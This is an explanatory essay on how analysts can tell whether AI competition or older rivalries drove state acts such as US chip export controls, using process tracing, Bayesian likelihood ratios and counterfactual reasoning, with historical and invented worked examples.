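# Telling whether AI or an older cause is behind a change in state behaviour

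## What does it mean to say that AI caused a state to act?

To attribute an act of state is to work out which of several pressures led a government to do it. Historians have long faced this question over wars and treaties, and it now often arises over artificial intelligence (AI). Governments restrict exports of computer chips, subsidise chip factories, withhold minerals and stage military drills. Officials and commentators often explain such acts by AI competition, meaning rivalry between states over who develops, controls or uses advanced AI. Many of the acts also have an older cause, a motive or pressure that was already influencing the state before AI became a matter of high policy. Analysts have three main ways of telling the two apart. They can compare explanations with the evidence of how officials reached the decision (process tracing), ask what would have happened without AI (counterfactual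 analysis), or count how often states did such things before (base rates). Each method requires a clear claim to test, and "AI caused it" is rarely clear.

On 9 August 2022 President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip factories in the United States. On 7 October the US Commerce Department issued export controls (rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a government licence for them) on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Both measures came before 30 November, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to a mass public. Seen from late 2026, though, the three events look like one story, in which Washington saw AI coming, secured its own supply of chips and cut off its rival's. Members of Congress had introduced the subsidy law in June 2020, according to *State of the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (2022),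 a report by the American chipmakers' trade association, SIA, which attributed the law to the pandemic, other shocks to the supply of chips, and geopolitical tension.

The dates rule out ChatGPT and the public excitement that followed it as causes of either act, but AI competition could still have been a cause. Governments and their advisers were worrying about AI well before the public was. China had a national AI plan in 2017. In 2020 *AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was already arguing that hardware was the natural target for US controls, since general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms made poor ones. Observers disagreed about the October 2022 rule from the start. The title of one think tank's analysis, CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, tied the rule to AI, while a legal analysis, JD Supra's *Export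 Controls on Chips to China*, placed it in a series of escalations in the US–China trade war.

### Why coincidence is hard to rule out

The usual evidence that AI caused a state to act is that the act came soon after an advance in AI. This is weak evidence because there is nearly always a recent one. Companies have released notable models every few months for years, and lately every few weeks, so even an act timed at random would seem to be a response to one of them.

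Other trends make it harder to tell whether AI caused a state to act. While AI improved, relations between the United States and China worsened, the dispute over Taiwan intensified, and governments returned to subsidising favoured industries. Because these trends rose over the same decade, they look connected, and an act that belongs to one will coincide fairly well with the others.

AI investment and a change in state behaviour may also share a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) discusses the general pattern, in which one event produces two others and a careless observer concludes that one of the two depends on the other. Suppose that hostility between two states leads both to spend more on AI and hold more naval exercises. Spending and exercises will then rise together, even though cutting the AI budget to zero would not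 cancel a single exercise. Even a strong correlation between AI investment and military activity is therefore not enough to distinguish this case from one in which AI drives the exercises.

### Whether, when and how

The simplest test of a cause is whether the effect would have happened without it. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory on this test in 1973, in which one actual event depends causally on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. The test allows only a yes or a no, and most acts of state would have happened in some form even if any one of their causes had been absent.

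Lewis later met the same difficulty in a much plainer case. David Lewis (2000), in *Causation As Influence*, took up the hanging of Ned Kelly, the Australian outlaw. Kelly was mortal and would have died sooner or later anyway. Nobody concludes that the hanging did not cause his death, because without it he would have died at another time and in another way. Lewis therefore widened the test. On the wider version, something is a cause if without it the effect would not have occurred at all, or would have occurred at a different time, or in a different manner. (He went on to refine this further, but the three-part version is the useful one for politics.)

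Applied to states, it gives three questions to ask about every act. Would the act have happened at all without AI? Would it have happened at the same time and on the same scale? Would it have taken the same form? Lewis considered only time and manner, not scale. Scale is grouped with timing here because governments tend to decide how fast and how much to do in the same budget decision.

Three invented cases show the difference. AI determines whether a state acts if a country that has traded peacefully with its neighbour for decades bans processor sales to it solely because the neighbour's laboratories are close to building a dangerous AI system. AI determines when and on what scale a state acts if a country that had budgeted for one chip factory by 2035 builds three by 2030 after a rival unveils a powerful model. AI determines how a state acts if a country already set on retaliating over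 a fishing dispute cuts off its rival's supply of AI processors rather than aircraft engines, because losing the processors would hurt the rival most.

In the fishing case, the state would have retaliated anyway, but AI is the reason it did so with a processor ban. People can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether AI "caused" the ban, depending on whether they mean the form of the retaliation or the decision to retaliate at all. Much of the dispute over real chip policy is like this.

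Lewis saw that if any difference of time or manner is enough, as the wider test allows, almost everything becomes a cause of almost everything. In his example, a victim takes poison on a full stomach, which makes the poison act more slowly. The exact moment of death therefore depends on dinner, but dinner would not be listed as a cause of death. Lewis's answer was that people may ignore negligible differences, much as they may call a box empty when there is a little dust in it. AI makes many small differences to what states do. It may add a paragraph to a minister's speech, or bring an announcement forward by a week to coincide with a summit. A workable threshold is whether the difference would matter to those whom the act affects, such as the firms that lose a market or the navy that has to respond. Some cases will still be borderline, and Lewis himself thought that influence comes in degrees.

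Sometimes AI changes none of the three. It is then only a label, a public reason given for an act it did not affect. A ministry might rename its long-planned harbour extension the "AI Logistics Gateway" and still build the same harbour on the same dates and budget. Lewis's paper gives a useful example, in which a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers obey the senior officer, so only the major's order affects what they do. If the major had shouted "Retreat!" they would have retreated, but a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing. To test whether AI is only a label, one can imagine the AI part of the story changed, with everything else held fixed, and ask whether the act would change too.

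Officials who use the AI label may believe it, or they may know that a legislature funds AI more readily than harbours. A government may also act because of AI while talking only of national security. So whether an announcement mentions AI is a poor guide to whether AI caused the action. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes US export controls, announced a new chip rule in November 2026, its press release (BIS, 2026) used the term "super intelligence" throughout and never "artificial intelligence". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), written for the law firm's clients, described the same rule as a control on "advanced computing" chips, though the choice of words made no difference to which chips the rule covered.

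### Acts about chips and acts about AI

Much of the evidence on AI competition is about chips. Chips are physical goods that can be counted and that cross borders, and governments can tax, subsidise or ban them. AI models are harder to observe, so analysts use chip policy as a proxy for AI competition. But chips also go into phones, cars, washing machines, missiles and the supercomputers that simulate nuclear explosions, so a state's action on chips is not necessarily about AI.

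An AI chip is a processor suited to training or running large AI models. A laptop's ordinary processor, its central processing unit (CPU), works through varied tasks largely one after another. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of similar calculations that don't have to wait for one another, and AI chips do many of them at once. They also use less exact numbers, which saves transistors without spoiling the result, and move data in and out of memory faster. CSET estimated that AI chips are tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than CPUs on AI work, and that a thousandfold gain equals 26 years of ordinary CPU improvement. AI chips perform poorly on other kinds of task. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens.

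How well chips serve as a proxy for AI depends on the year. In 2021, the last full year before the subsidy law and the export controls, computers accounted for 31.5% of world chip sales by value, communications equipment for 30.7%, and cars for 12.4%. SIA had no separate category for AI in these figures. Chips for AI data centres would have been counted under computers, along with chips for laptops and office servers, and SIA linked that year's growth in the computer category to people working and studying from home.

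By 2025 the same category was growing for another reason. Sales of chips for computers rose by more than 60% that year, and the industry's statistics body, WSTS, attributed the rise to data centres and AI in *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26 in 2025 to 796B*. The research firm Gartner (2026) estimated that AI chips, including the memory and networking parts that go with them, made up nearly a third of the $793 billion that the world spent on chips in 2025, and forecast that they would make up more than half by 2029. The consultancy Deloitte, in its *Semiconductor Industry Outlook*, already put AI chips at roughly half of chip revenue for 2026, but less than 0.2% of the number of chips sold.

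Measured by the value of the market, a policy on chips in 2026 can much more reasonably be called an AI policy than one in 2021 could, though more than 99% of chips by number still have nothing to do with AI data centres. Policymakers in 2020 and 2022 were dealing with a car industry short of parts, and it is easy to misread their decisions in light of the 2026 market.

Market shares cannot establish a government's motives. Government buyers accounted for only 1.0% of chip demand in 2021, but that doesn't make defence 1.0% of the reason governments cared about chips. AI could likewise have weighed heavily with officials when it was a small part of the trade. The shares do give a rough idea of how much else an act about chips affects. A rule that covers only processors above some very high speed affects little besides AI and supercomputing, so AI is an obvious candidate for the motive, whereas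 a subsidy open to any chip factory affects nearly everything that uses chips. Even the narrow rule leaves room for doubt, since the same GPUs can train language models or simulate warheads.

### When AI became state policy, and what was there before

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Stanford University's DigiChina project published the text in English within two weeks (*Full Translation*, 2017). DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) described the plan as an ambitious roadmap with targets through 2030. President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI in February 2019. In 2021 a commission set up by Congress and chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt told lawmakers that the United States had to win an AI competition with China. The chip controls and ChatGPT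 followed in the autumn of 2022. Trump, back in office, signed a new order on AI leadership in January 2025, and in July his administration published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race".

The latest entry is the BIS rule of November 2026, which is meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in other countries to rent computing power that they may not buy. BIS filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The timing also shows how closely AI is tied to older disputes. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reported for the Associated Press that Trump left for Asia on the day of the filing, expecting to meet the Chinese leader Xi Jinping for the third time that year, during a fragile trade truce.

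The older causes have their own calendar.

| Older cause | An early date | Recent acts it might explain |
|---|---|---|
| US limits on selling technology to communist rivals | 1949, when Congress passed a peacetime export-control law | US chip controls |
| The dispute over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims | 1949; Chinese missile tests and large drills near the island in 1995–96 | Chinese drills around Taiwan |
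| State support for national chip industries | 1987, when Congress agreed to share the cost of Sematech, a chip research consortium | Chip factory subsidies |
| Chinese leverage over rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics | 2010, when shipments to Japan stalled during a quarrel over islands | Chinese rare-earth controls |
| The US–China trade war | 2018, when the two countries began raising tariffs on each other | Controls on both sides |

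Most of these are decades older than any national AI plan, so for drills and subsidies AI can only have added to something already under way. The trade war is a harder case because it began a year after China's AI plan, and the American complaint behind the tariffs was largely about technology. For the chip controls, then, timing cannot separate AI from the older rivalry, and the evidence has to come from how officials made the decision.

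## How can evidence about a decision show what drove it?

Political scientists use process tracing to explain single cases. An analyst tracing how officials arrived at a chip rule asks who wanted it, when drafting began, which chips the drafters chose to cover and what they argued about. The method suits acts of state because it doesn't need a large set of similar cases, and few acts of state closely resemble one another.

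### Four tests

Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, likened the method to detective work, with hypotheses as the suspects. He sorted clues into four tests, adapting a scheme that Stephen Van Evera published in 1997 and Andrew Bennett later revised. The tests differ in whether a hypothesis must pass to be true and whether passing is enough to establish it. Passing a straw-in-the-wind test is neither necessary nor sufficient. A true hypothesis must pass a hoop test, but passing does not establish it. Passing a smoking-gun test does establish a hypothesis, though a true one may fail. A true hypothesis must pass a doubly decisive test, and passing is enough to establish it.

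| Test | Effect of a pass on the hypothesis | Effect of a failure on the hypothesis | Effect of a pass on its rivals | Effect of a failure on its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Keeps it relevant, does not confirm it | Weakens it slightly | Weakens them slightly | Strengthens them slightly |
| Hoop | Keeps it relevant, does not confirm it | Eliminates it | Weakens them somewhat | Strengthens them somewhat |
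| Smoking gun | Confirms it | Weakens it somewhat | Weakens them substantially | Strengthens them somewhat |
| Doubly decisive | Confirms it | Eliminates it | Eliminates them | Strengthens them substantially |

Collier's running example is "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, John Straker, is found dead. Holmes finds a bill in Straker's pocket for an expensive dress that Straker's wife knows nothing about. The bill suggests money trouble, and so a motive for cheating in a race, but an honest man could carry one too, so it is a straw in the wind. News that a trade minister toured an AI laboratory a month before signing a chip rule is the same kind of evidence. Several such clues pointing the same way can make a respectable case.

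Hoop tests rule out explanations that fail them. In the story, the suspect Fitzroy Simpson owned a stick that could have been the weapon. If he hadn't, Holmes could have ruled him out, but owning it made him no more likely to be guilty than any other man with a heavy stick. In politics the most common hoop test is timing, because a cause cannot come after its effect. This test rules out ChatGPT as a cause of the October 2022 chip controls, because it was released a month later, but AI competition remains a possible cause.

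Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, showed that passing a hoop test supports a claim more when the test is harder to pass. One example is the claim that women have high status in the Indian state of Kerala. If they do, their literacy and life expectancy should be fairly high, and both are. Few places that poor could show the same, so the pass is real support. But every act of state since 2017 came after China's AI plan, including those that had nothing to do with AI, so the fact that a decision came after the plan is almost no evidence that AI drove it.

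A smoking gun, by contrast, strongly supports an explanation if it is found. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", someone drugs the stable boy by hiding opium in his curried mutton. The dish came from Straker's kitchen, so the plot must have begun in Straker's household. The equivalent for a chip rule would be minutes showing that a head of government refused to sign, heard a briefing on a rival's new AI model, and then signed, citing the briefing. Few decisions leave a document like that, and its absence usually counts for little against the explanation. Mahoney qualifies this point too. If a government routinely publishes full minutes, and its ministers routinely explain themselves in them, a true AI explanation would probably have left a trace, so finding none is substantial evidence against it.

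Doubly decisive tests are rare. Bennett advises combining several tests until together they support one explanation and eliminate the others, and Collier repeats this advice.

The same clue can count as different tests for different people. A reader who believes that timid men never commit savage murders will treat Simpson's timidity as a failed hoop test and rule him out, while a reader who thinks they seldom do will only doubt his guilt a little. Similarly, a chip rule that covers only very fast processors is a smoking gun to anyone who thinks only AI developers need them, but a straw in the wind to someone who remembers that weapons laboratories need them too. Both read the rule correctly, but they disagree about how surprising such a rule would be if AI were not the reason for it.

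### From events to causes

Records may show that a cabinet discussed AI in March and approved a chip rule in May without showing that the discussion led to the approval. In *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, Wang (2026) proposed examining the details of the act as a partial remedy. Different causes may produce the same kind of act, but usually with different contents, at different times and through different people.

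Wang's main example is a study by Vesla Weaver of the harsh crime laws that the US Congress passed between about 1965 and 1972. Weaver argued that politicians who had lost the fight over civil rights took up crime to regain control of the agenda, rather than because crime was rising or because voters resented the civil rights movement. Crime had been rising for nearly a decade before national politicians made much of it, and polls showed little public concern until 1966, after the first of the new laws. The bills singled out riots, although property offences were the fastest-growing category of crime. One amendment sent federal police money to state governments instead of to cities, a change too technical for angry voters to have demanded. Most of the sponsors had defended segregation.

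An analyst can ask the same questions about a chip rule: which chips it covers, whether officials began work on it before or after the advance in AI that supposedly prompted it, and whether it came from an office that had restricted trade with the same country for years or from a new one that deals with AI. The rule's contents are evidence mainly of how AI affected it, and the dates are evidence mainly of when. It is harder to tell from either whether the rule would have existed without AI.

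Each step between the supposed cause and the act also needs evidence of its own. On this much writers on the method agree, according to Clarke, in *Process Tracing*: whoever traces a process must look for the intermediate links. Clarke retells a case in which following the steps changed the size of an effect enormously. On the night of the 2000 US presidential election, television networks announced that Al Gore had won Florida while the polls in ten western, heavily Republican counties had twelve minutes left to run. John Lott, using a statistical comparison, estimated that early announcements that night had cost George W. Bush between 7,500 and 37,500 votes. Henry Brady followed the voters instead. About 379,000 people in those counties meant to vote. At most 4,200 of them had yet to do so when the networks made the call, at most 840 of those heard it, at most 560 of those favoured Bush,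 and at most 56 of those stayed at home because of it. (Lott seems to have counted an earlier false report that the polls had closed as well, so the two estimates don't cover quite the same thing, but this hardly accounts for a gap of that size.)

A speech about an AI race may reach millions of people but not the officials drafting a rule, or it may reach those officials only after they have settled the rule's list of chips.

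### Weighing evidence by the rival

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, argued that analysts don't need to sort clues into tests at all, because evidence supports a hypothesis to a greater or lesser degree. They use Bayes's rule, a theorem about how new evidence should change a belief. For two rival hypotheses, meaning competing explanations worded so that only one of them can be true, the rule is:

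posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on the first hypothesis against its rival before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the first hypothesis is true as it is if the rival is true. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which are the odds after considering the evidence. With several pieces of evidence, one multiplies by each ratio in turn. Odds of 1:3 mean a probability of 25%.

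Evidence doesn't help decide between two hypotheses if it fits both equally well. Suppose a government announces a chip rule on grounds of national security. It would almost certainly use that wording, with a probability of, say, 0.95, whether AI competition or an old military rivalry drove the rule. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the wording doesn't change the odds between the explanations. Many commentators on AI and geopolitics make the mistake of listing facts that fit an AI explanation without checking whether the older explanation fits them too. Evidence can fit a hypothesis fairly well and still count against it, if it fits the rival better.

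The tests are extreme cases of the ratio. In a hoop test, the evidence is almost certain if the hypothesis is true, so failing to find it nearly rules the hypothesis out. In a smoking-gun test, the evidence is very improbable under the rival, so finding it raises the hypothesis's odds many times over. Bennett once illustrated a smoking gun with a clue that has a probability of 0.2 under the hypothesis and 0.05 under the alternative. Finding the clue multiplies the odds by four. Failing to find it multiplies them by 0.8/0.95, a drop of about a sixth. Fairfield and Charman thought a factor of four too weak for a smoking gun, and suggested something nearer a thousand for evidence that strongly favours one side.

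This reasoning depends on naming the rival explanation. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a murder in which the police find suspect A's glove at the scene. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger to A, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have taken and planted it. The hypothesis "A did not do it" covers both possibilities, so it gives no single figure for how surprising the glove would be.

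Fairfield and Charman's real case is a 2005 reform in Chile that abolished a tax subsidy mainly benefiting the rich. Fairfield argued that the reform passed because the president, during an election campaign about inequality, publicly challenged the right-wing opposition to prove that it cared about the issue. Members of the governing coalition said in interviews that they had considered scrapping the subsidy in several earlier reforms but gave up each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman judged this testimony a thousand times more probable under Fairfield's explanation than under a rival one, that Chile's consensual party system produced the reform, since the same party system had failed to produce it on every earlier occasion. A second rival explanation was that the right's wealthy supporters had less money in the subsidised assets by 2005. The testimony was only about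 twice as probable under Fairfield's explanation as under this one, so it was weak evidence against it.

"AI or not AI" is a poor pair of hypotheses for the same reason. An analyst who asks whether AI drove a chip rule has to name the other possible causes, such as a trade war, a fear of missiles or lobbying by domestic chipmakers, because the evidence will weigh differently against each.

### A worked example

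Imagine that a state forbids its firms to sell fast processors to a neighbour, and that the two have been military rivals for decades. One hypothesis is that the rule would not exist without AI. The rival is that it would exist anyway, because of the older quarrel. Let the prior odds be 1:3. (In practice an analyst would try to take them from how often the state imposed such rules before AI mattered.)

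The first piece of evidence is that the rule's official text names AI as a reason. That is very likely (0.9) if the rule exists because of AI, but also fairly likely (0.6) if it doesn't, since AI is a fashionable reason to give. The second is that the rule's speed thresholds catch the chips AI developers use and little else. The estimated probability of that is 0.6 if the rule exists because of AI and 0.1 if it would exist anyway. The third is that the state had already restricted the same firms before anyone in government talked about AI. The estimated probability of that is 0.9 if the older quarrel is behind the rule and 0.5 if AI is.

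| Evidence | Probability if the rule would not exist without AI | Probability if it would exist anyway | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text names AI | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1:2 |
| The thresholds match AI chips | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 3:1 |
| Earlier rules hit the same firms | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 5:3 |

Odds of 5:3 are a probability of about 62%. The AI hypothesis began as the less likely of the two and is now the more likely, almost entirely because of the thresholds.

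But the figure of 0.1 is wrong. It is the probability of such thresholds if AI had nothing to do with the rule, whereas the rival hypothesis is only that there would have been a rule in any case. If the state would have acted anyway and AI determined only how, as in the fishing dispute, the thresholds would look the same as if AI had determined whether it acted.

A more reasonable figure might be 0.3. The ratio for the thresholds then falls from 6 to 2, the final odds fall to 5:9, and the probability drops to about 36%. Changing this one figure makes a probable explanation improbable, yet no one can measure it and two careful people could easily disagree about it.

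A second reason to distrust 0.1 is that the ratios should be multiplied only if each one takes account of the evidence already counted. Officials who have written "AI" into a rule's preamble are more likely to draw its thresholds around AI chips, whatever first moved them to act, because the rule would otherwise look incoherent. Fairfield and Charman insist on adjusting each ratio for the earlier evidence, but admit that this can be extremely difficult.

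They also acknowledge that social scientists have no agreed way of turning an interview or a memo into a probability, and that writing down a number can hide vagueness instead of removing it. Their full treatment of the Chilean reform was longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases. They find the arithmetic more useful for locating disagreements than for settling them. In the invented case, two analysts who reach 62% and 36% can see that they agree about the text and the earlier rules, and that they should find out why the drafters chose those thresholds.

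### "This matters, too"

Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, argued that Bayesian process tracing, as it then stood, introduced more bias than it removed. One of the objections was that explanations in political science often overlap. A scholar who says that greed motivates rebels need not deny that grievance does, and many hypotheses claim only that "this matters, too". If both explanations can be true, evidence for one is not evidence against the other, and treating them as exclusive rivals distorts the result.

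Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, replied that the problem is how the hypotheses are worded. Two mutually exclusive hypotheses can involve the same causes if they describe different roles for them. For example, greed may be the main motive for a rebellion, or grievance may be. Each may add independently to the pressure until enough people cross a threshold. Or greedy leaders may need aggrieved followers, so that neither is enough alone. All four accounts involve greed and grievance, but at most one is true of a given rebellion. "Grievance matters" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify how much grievance matters or by what route, so nobody can say what evidence to expect if it is true.

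Zaks is right that causes overlap, and it would be odd to insist on a single cause for most acts of state. The reply still meets the objection, because the causes can overlap as long as the claims about them do not. In practice, though, analysts have no rule for deciding when their list of explanations is complete, and Fairfield and Charman say that anyone who thinks of a new one must go back and reassign the prior odds.

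"AI mattered" is a claim of the kind that Bennett and colleagues reject. The questions of whether, when and how supply a better set:

- Without AI, the state would not have acted at all.
- Without AI, the state would have acted, but at another time or on another scale, whether or not the form would also have differed.
- Without AI, the state would have acted at the same time and on the same scale, but in another form.
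- Without AI, the state would have done the same thing, at the same time, on the same scale and in the same form, so that AI is only a label.

Exactly one of these must be true of any act, if we ignore differences too small to matter. They can still mislead when AI and an older cause would each have been enough alone (overdetermination), because the act would still have happened if either one had been absent.

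The invented chip rule looks different when all four explanations are considered. If each has a prior probability of 25%, the odds on the first stay at 1:3. The figures already given for the official text and the earlier restrictions still apply, with the "exist anyway" figures used for the other three explanations. Only the thresholds need new figures. They are as likely if AI decided the rule's form as if it decided whether there was a rule, so the probability is 0.6 in both cases. If AI was only a label, the thresholds are a coincidence or a by-product of some other aim, such as slowing weapons research, and 0.1 is fair. If AI hurried or enlarged the rule, it may or may not have shaped the form as well, so the probability is perhaps 0.2.

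| What AI decided | Probability before the evidence | Probability of such thresholds | Probability after all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there was a rule | 25% | 0.6 | 36% |
| When, or on what scale | 25% | 0.2 | 14% |
| How, meaning its form only | 25% | 0.6 | 43% |
| Nothing (label) | 25% | 0.1 | 7% |

The corrected figure for the simpler calculation, 0.3, is the average of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. On this evidence, the fuller calculation gives a 93% probability that AI changed something about the rule but only a 36% probability that there would have been no rule without it, a distinction the simpler calculation could not show. The most likely explanation is that the state would have acted anyway and used AI to choose how to act.

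### How far to trust the record

Such a calculation is only as good as the evidence that goes into it, and most evidence about governments consists of what people say. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating an interview or press release as evidence that a certain source said something, then asking how likely that source would have been to say it under each hypothesis. In their example, a president's adviser says that Congress passed a pension reform because the president had won over the public. The adviser would have every reason to say this if it were true, but also if the president's staff had bribed Congress. How much the remark changes the odds therefore depends on how likely the adviser would be to lie if there had been bribery.

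*Official reasons* are weakest as evidence when they are convenient. World trade rules let governments restrict exports for national security, so a government has a legal motive to cite security whatever its real concern, just as a ministry seeking funds has a motive to cite AI. An inconvenient reason is better evidence. If a ministry could easily have won applause by calling its factory subsidy an AI policy but instead defended it as a way to save jobs in a declining region, jobs were probably a large part of the reason. Silence about AI can also be convenient, so it may be weak evidence that AI played no part. A government that fears its rival's AI programme may not want to reveal which chips it thinks the programme lacks.

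Counting official mentions of AI does not reliably show whether AI is driving decisions. Mahoney describes a dispute over health in Kerala, where people report a great deal of illness. Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen doubted that this meant people there were sicker, since reports also depend on how people perceive and talk about illness. A rise in ministers' references to AI could likewise mean that AI is driving more decisions, or just that ministers have learned to mention it.

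*Leaks* can be useful because officials often wrote the leaked documents for colleagues and had no need to impress the public. An internal memo that compares options for a rule is usually better evidence of motive than the announcement that followed. But someone chose to release that memo and not another, commonly to win an argument inside the government, and the leaker may have been on the losing side. An anonymous quotation is weaker evidence than a document because it is also shaped by the leaker's motives but lacks the memo's detail. If five newspapers report that AI drove a decision and all five spoke to the same adviser, their reports amount to one piece of evidence. Fairfield and Charman similarly treated a former Chilean president and a finance ministry official as a single source, because the two had surely discussed the matter and would tell the same story whichever explanation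 was true.

They still let that joint testimony multiply the odds by ten because they trusted the people concerned, although the story flattered the government those people had served. A more suspicious reader would have allowed less, and *memoirs* usually call for that suspicion. Memoirists write years later, knowing which of their worries turned out to be important. An official who restricted chip sales in 2020 for a mixture of reasons had an incentive by 2026 to remember the AI reason best, because it makes the decision look far-sighted. Memoirs are more useful on matters that do the writer no credit, and on plain facts that others can check, such as who attended a meeting.

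*Drafting dates* are the hardest evidence to distort. Bills carry the date they were introduced, agencies publish dated requests for comment, and officials save dated files. A draft that predates any discussion of AI in the government shows that AI did not prompt officials to write it. AI may still have played a part in the final act, because ministries keep many drafts that nobody ever signs, and AI may be why a minister revived this one. Comparing successive drafts gives better evidence. If the first version covered all advanced processors and the second, written after a rival released a powerful model, covered only AI chips, the change is good evidence that AI shaped the form of the act.

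Some government records are closed to outsiders. In the United States, classified papers have generally become due for release after 25 years, with many exceptions, so the internal case for the 2022 controls may stay closed until the late 2040s. Closed archives make smoking-gun evidence hard to find, so its absence is only weak evidence against a hypothesis. They also weaken hoop tests, which look for records that must exist if the hypothesis is true, because an analyst can declare a failure only after looking where those records would be.

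Finding no memo that credits AI with a decision is weaker evidence against AI's role when government files are secret. Suppose that if AI had determined whether a rule came about, there would be an 80% chance of an internal memo saying so, and that otherwise there would be no such memo. If all the government's files are open, the probability of finding no memo is 0.2 if AI was decisive and 1 if it was not, so finding none cuts the odds on AI to a fifth of what they were. If such a memo has only a 5% chance of becoming public, the probability of finding none when AI was decisive rises to 0.96, and the odds fall by only 4%.

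In Washington, Congress holds hearings, firms comment in writing on draft rules, and officials talk to reporters. The Chinese leadership publishes almost nothing about its internal deliberations. Finding no sign that AI figured in a decision is therefore modest evidence that it played no part in an American rule, but almost no evidence in the case of a Chinese one. Analysts of Chinese acts have to rely much more on what outsiders can observe, such as a regulation's text, the date it took effect, the goods it covers, or the number of aircraft in a drill.

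## What would have happened without AI?

Even a complete record of a decision would not fully settle whether AI caused it, because the record would cover only what happened. Saying that AI caused a government to restrict chip exports implies that without AI it would not have done so, or would have done so at another time or in another form. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had one thing been different.

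Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, explained why analysts of single events can't avoid claims about what would have happened otherwise. With one event and one suspected cause, they have nothing to compare the event with (in statistical terms, they have negative degrees of freedom). They have to add cases, and Fearon thought they could do so only by imagining the same event without the suspected cause or by finding real events that resemble it but lack the cause.

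Fearon's main example of an imagined case concerns the First World War. Stephen Van Evera blamed the war partly on a "cult of the offensive", the belief among European leaders that whoever struck first would gain a great advantage. To support this, he reasoned that if the same leaders had known that defence was stronger, they would have been slower to mobilise, and the quarrel between Austria and Serbia would probably have stayed local. This reasoning is only as good as the facts about 1914 it relies on and the general principle that leaders act on what they expect a war to cost.

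An analyst needs at least two imagined cases to rank two causes. To claim that AI mattered more to a chip rule than the US–China trade war did, the analyst should compare a world with AI but no trade war to one with the trade war but no AI, and argue that the rule would have been more likely in the first.

A factor can also pass the counterfactual test without explaining much. If nobody had invented the transistor, no government would have restricted chips in 2022, but the transistor doesn't explain the restrictions. Fearon suggested that a cause should also make the outcome noticeably more likely than the many other outcomes that could have followed. The transistor doesn't meet this condition, because it made thousands of chip policies possible without making any one of them more likely than the rest.

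### Rules for a good counterfactual

Historians have often distrusted counterfactual reasoning. E. H. Carr dismissed it as a parlour game in which players choose whichever turning point suits their politics. *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996) proposed rules to make it less arbitrary, and *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy, 2015) revised and extended them. Three of these rules matter most here.

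A counterfactual should change as little history as possible. Changing very few votes in Florida would have made Al Gore president in 2001, so it is fair to ask whether he would have invaded Iraq. (Frank Harvey, who studied Gore's beliefs, likely advisers and political constraints, concluded that he probably would have.) It is much less useful to ask whether there would have been a Cold War if the Soviet Union had been a democracy, because whatever made it democratic by 1945 would have changed countless other things too. Decisions that officials nearly took are good starting points, but an option they rejected because it cost too much is a poor one, since the analyst would have to change the costs as well.

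*The altered facts should be consistent with one another.* Philosophers call this cotenability. Scott Sagan objected to Van Evera that if the great powers had believed in defence in 1914, they could not have credibly threatened to march to the aid of their allies, and this might have invited other wars. Removing the cult of the offensive would therefore also have made alliances less credible, which also bore on the outcome. Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have grown without railways, supposing that other inventions, including the car, would have filled the gap. Jon Elster similarly objected that a society able to build cars could also have built railways.

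*Analysts should spell out the steps to the outcome.* For a chip rule, the steps might be that a security official never hears a certain briefing, the official's office drops its draft, and no other office picks the draft up. Each step needs support from what analysts know about how governments behave, and the chain should be short because uncertainty grows with each step. Five steps that are each 80% likely, given the ones before, have a 33% chance of all happening. Levy also advised testing each counterfactual against a rival one, much as analysts use process tracing to test an explanation against its rivals.

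### Which world without AI?

The question "what would the state have done without AI?" breaks the rule that a counterfactual should change as little of history as possible. AI research goes back to the 1950s, and the machine learning of the 2010s grew out of fast graphics chips and the huge quantity of text and pictures on the internet. Whatever prevented AI would probably also have changed the chip industry, and perhaps trade between the United States and China, in ways that go beyond the effects of AI's absence.

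Machine learning in turn changed the chip industry. Chip designers redesigned their graphics processors for it, and cloud companies began buying those processors by the hundred thousand. Nobody can say with confidence which companies would lead the industry without that demand, or which of their products a government would think worth restricting.

It is also true by definition that no government would have banned the sale of AI chips in a world without AI, because the chips would not exist. That doesn't settle whether a government that did ban them would otherwise have banned the sale of some other fast processor.

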